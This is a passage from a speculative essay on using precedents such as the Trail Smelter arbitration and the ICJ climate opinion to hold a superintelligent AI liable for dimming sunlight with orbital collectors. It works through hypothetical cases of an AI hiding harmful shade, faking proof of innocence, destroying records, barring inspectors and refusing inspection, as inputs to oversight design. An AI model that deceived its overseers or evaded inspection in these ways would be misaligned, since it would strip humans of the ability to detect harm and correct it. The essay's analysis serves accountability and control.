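The Americans also alleged that the fumes had injured plants without burning their leaves, for example by stunting their growth or making crops less nutritious. The tribunal accepted such hidden losses when other evidence supported them. It awarded money for smaller harvests and made some allowance for damage to young trees, although it could not calculate the amount accurately. But it found no proof that the fumes had harmed livestock by making their feed less nourishing. In 1941 it also found that the United States had failed to prove any injury to crops or trees since October 1937, even though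 recorders in American territory still detected the gas. Under this approach, finding an AI's dust in the stratosphere would not be enough to prove damage.

The United States claimed about 2.1 million dollars, including interest, and received 78,000. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let fumes from its territory injure another state, if the case is "of serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. It based this rule on US Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states. Courts do not assign a probability to "clear and convincing", but the standard is stricter than "more likely than not" and less strict than the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt".

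The tribunal was much less strict about the amount of damage. Once it knew that the fumes had caused harm, it accepted a reasonable estimate, because otherwise a polluter could avoid paying if its damage was hard to measure. The same approach would suit the earlier fingerprint example, in which the scaling factor for shade was between 0.33 and 0.75. A tribunal that accepted this evidence could rule that shade existed and base the remedy on the best estimate, 0.54.

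The tribunal also wisely postponed part of its decision. In 1938 it did not know enough about the valley's winds to set permanent rules for the smelter, so both governments gave it until after October 1940. Scientists used the time to track the gas with balloons and aircraft, at Canada's expense. Meanwhile, the tribunal limited the smelter's emissions, most strictly during the weeks when plants were most sensitive. A tribunal judging an AI would also need the power to set temporary limits during an inquiry, because a swarm of collectors that doubled every year would be four times as large after two years.

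### Significant harm and many contributors

International lawyers now usually speak of "significant" rather than "serious" harm. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, explained in 2001 that significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It must have a real and objectively measurable harmful effect on something such as health, property, farming or the environment. A shade of 100 ppm could eventually be detectable without being significant. But the Commission also included activities with a low probability of causing a disaster, so a swarm that was harmless under good control might be covered if losing control of it could darken the Earth.

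The law of shared causes has developed mainly around climate change, to which every country contributes. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on states' duties. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* reports that states owe the international community as a whole a duty to prevent significant cross-border harm. According to ASIL, the American Society of International Law, the court acknowledged that connecting climate damage to one state's actions is harder than tracing local pollution, but said it was not impossible. The court required "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus", judged case by case.

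The court distinguished two questions. One is whether climate change caused a particular event or trend, which scientists can help answer. The other is how much of the resulting damage a particular state or group of states caused. Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change* describes the standard as flexible enough for harm that many parties cause together. An AI could not use this opinion to escape blame merely because human factories or other AIs had contributed. But the court gave no formula for dividing the damage among those who caused it.

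Proving damage requires evidence for every step between the activity and the harm. *Approaches, challenges and applications of climate change impact attribution* (Undorf, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2026) reviews how scientists trace such chains from emissions to effects on nature and people. Suppose humans claim that the region received less sunlight, that shade caused the loss, that the AI's collectors cast the shade and that the lost light ruined a harvest. If each claim has a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only about 66 per cent. A tribunal that checked each step separately might wrongly conclude that it had clear and convincing evidence.

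Proving that a party broke a rule is often easier than proving that it caused damage. The court treated a state's breach of its obligations as the wrongful act, rather than the emission of greenhouse gases in itself. The model clause likewise makes any undeclared shade a breach, however small, and the agreement could also make refusing an inspection a breach. Humans could then prove a breach with a photograph of an undeclared collector, without measuring any change in the climate.

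### Who has to prove what

The parties also have to decide who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. They could require humans to prove that the AI caused a change, or require the AI to prove that it did not. Alternatively, the AI could guarantee the region's condition and correct any change, whatever the cause. The table applies these rules to four imagined cases.

| What happened | Humans must prove the cause | The AI must prove its innocence | The AI guarantees the outcome |
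|---|---|---|---|
| The AI hides a harmful shade | It escapes | It is liable unless it can fake the proof | It must restore the light once the loss passes the limit |
| A year is very hot and nobody knows why | It is not liable | It is liable even if innocent | It must cool the Earth |
| A volcano cools the Earth | It is not liable | It can easily clear itself | It must warm the Earth |
| Human emissions warm the Earth | It is not liable | It can probably clear itself | It must cool the Earth or limit the emissions |

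**Humans prove the cause.** This is the usual rule, and it protects an innocent AI well. But if the parties require a 90 per cent probability of guilt, proving a violation in the example with a 1 per cent base rate would take three independent alarms. Only 51 per cent of violations set off all three, so about half would go unproven.

The rule also puts humans at a disadvantage because the AI holds most of the evidence. The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. Britain could not show who had laid the mines. In its 1949 judgment, the court let Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence because Albania had exclusive control of the waters, though it did not make Albania prove its innocence. It concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. Humans could ask for the same allowance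 wherever the AI kept them out.

**The AI proves its innocence.** An AI would know far more than humans about its own machines, but making it explain itself would tell the judges little if it could write a convincing defence whether or not it was guilty. Suppose an innocent AI would satisfy the judges 99 per cent of the time and a guilty one 95 per cent. If the probability of guilt was 1 per cent before the trial, a successful defence would reduce it only to 0.96 per cent, and a failed one would raise it only to about 5 per cent.

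An innocent AI might also be unable to prove that it didn't cause something like the unexplained heat of 2023. A better rule would require the AI to prove only things that humans can check, such as where its collectors are and how much heat they release. If it destroyed records of these things or kept inspectors away from the collectors, the judges could assume that the missing evidence would have counted against it.

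**The AI guarantees the outcome.** This rule seems to make attribution unnecessary, because observers would only have to show that the region had left its permitted range, and the AI would have to bring it back. The Trail tribunal took a small step toward such a guarantee in 1941, when it ruled that compensation would be due for future damage even if the smelter obeyed every operating rule. However, the damage still had to come from the smelter's fumes.

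A volcanic eruption shows how much power a full guarantee would give the AI. Suppose an eruption reduced the Earth's energy balance by 3 watts per square metre, roughly the peak effect of Mount Pinatubo. To cancel it with extra sunlight, the AI would need to add

3 × 4 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 17 watts per square metre,

or about 1.2 per cent of the normal sunlight. That would take at least 1.6 million square kilometres of mirrors, about three times the area of France, and the AI would have to keep them ready for the next eruption. Humans would have given it permission to build a machine that could also overheat the Earth.

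Human emissions would be a bigger problem, because guaranteeing the temperature would conflict with protecting sunlight. To cancel 1 watt per square metre of greenhouse warming, the AI would have to block about 0.4 per cent of the sunlight, more than 80 times the 50 ppm cap in the model clause. If the AI had to guarantee both, it would have the same reason to stop people from burning fuel as it would under a fixed baseline. Humans would also have less reason to cut their emissions if the AI had to deal with the consequences.

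A guarantee works better for a quantity that neither humans nor nature can change much. The AI could promise that the yearly average of sunlight reaching the Earth would never fall more than 0.3 per cent, or about 4 watts per square metre, below its 2019 minimum. The Sun's magnetism could not explain so large a fall. If the sunlight did fall that far, the AI would have to move its machines out of the way without waiting for a verdict. If that did not restore the light, humans could decide whether to accept mirrors to make up the loss.

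This promise would still allow a loss of 3,000 ppm, so it could not replace the 50 ppm cap. For disasters inside the region, the AI could promise food or equipment instead of a stable climate. It would then be more like an insurer, with no right to alter the weather. Humans might exaggerate their losses, but that would be far less dangerous than letting the AI manage the climate.

### What a finding is worth without enforcement

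The Trail decisions worked because neither government wanted to defy the tribunal. The judges noted that pollution from an American factory might someday harm Canada, so each country had a reason to want fair rules. Compliance also turned out to be profitable. Temby and Munton report that after zinc prices fell in the Depression, the smelter earned more from fertiliser and acid made from its captured sulphur than from zinc. A superintelligence might not fear human pollution, and it might gain nothing by obeying a human court.

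A finding can have some effect even if nobody can enforce it. Slaughter and May's *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States’ climate-related obligations* notes that the 2025 opinion does not bind states but is highly persuasive. China began inspecting its factories after scientists published evidence of new CFC-11 emissions, although nobody had forced it to. A finding would be most useful if the AI wanted to keep the agreement and had made a mistake, such as letting old collectors drift. It could also lead other AIs to distrust the offender, if any of them cared about broken promises.

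Humans would also have a few responses under their own control. They could refuse new permissions, stop trading with the AI and remove its software from their own instruments and power stations. But as in Thompson's model, a threat deters only if carrying it out would hurt humans less than the theft did.

How sure they must be depends on the response. Let p be the probability that the AI is guilty, F the harm that a response would do if the AI were innocent, and M the harm it would prevent if the AI were guilty. Humans should respond when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or when

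p > F/(F + M).

The values in the table are invented.

| Response | F | M | Respond when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for records and send a probe | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Require a pause in the suspected activity | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| End the agreement | 90 | 10 | 90% |

In the earlier example, one alarm gave a 14 per cent probability of guilt, which would justify an investigation but not a pause. Two independent alarms gave 72 per cent, enough for a pause. Ending the agreement requires far more certainty, partly because doing so would do little to stop an AI that humans could not control, and would remove whatever restraint the agreement still provided.

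The Trail tribunal included a response of this kind in its rules, and nobody had to prove damage to trigger it. One recorder stood six miles downstream from the smelter. If it showed at least 0.3 ppm of sulphur dioxide for two consecutive 20-minute periods in the growing season, and the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut its emissions by 4 tons of sulphur an hour. If the air was too still to disperse the gas, it had to stop completely. The United States also wanted a fixed payment every time the gas passed certain levels, but the tribunal thought this would burden the smelter unnecessarily.

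An agreement could similarly require the AI to turn its collectors edge-on to the Sun whenever two independent instruments recorded an unexplained dimming. The AI would lose little by obeying, so a refusal would be evidence of guilt. If an innocent AI would refuse 2 per cent of the time and a guilty one 50 per cent, a refusal after the first alarm would raise the probability of guilt from 14 to 80 per cent. A clever violator would probably refuse only when it would lose something by obeying, so compliance would be much weaker evidence of innocence than refusal would be of guilt.

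If the AI refused every request and humans could not make it stop, the finding would still give them time to prepare. They could store food, build greenhouses with electric light, and secure power stations that did not depend on the Sun. Those measures would help if sunlight faded slowly, but they could not sustain the present population if it disappeared completely.
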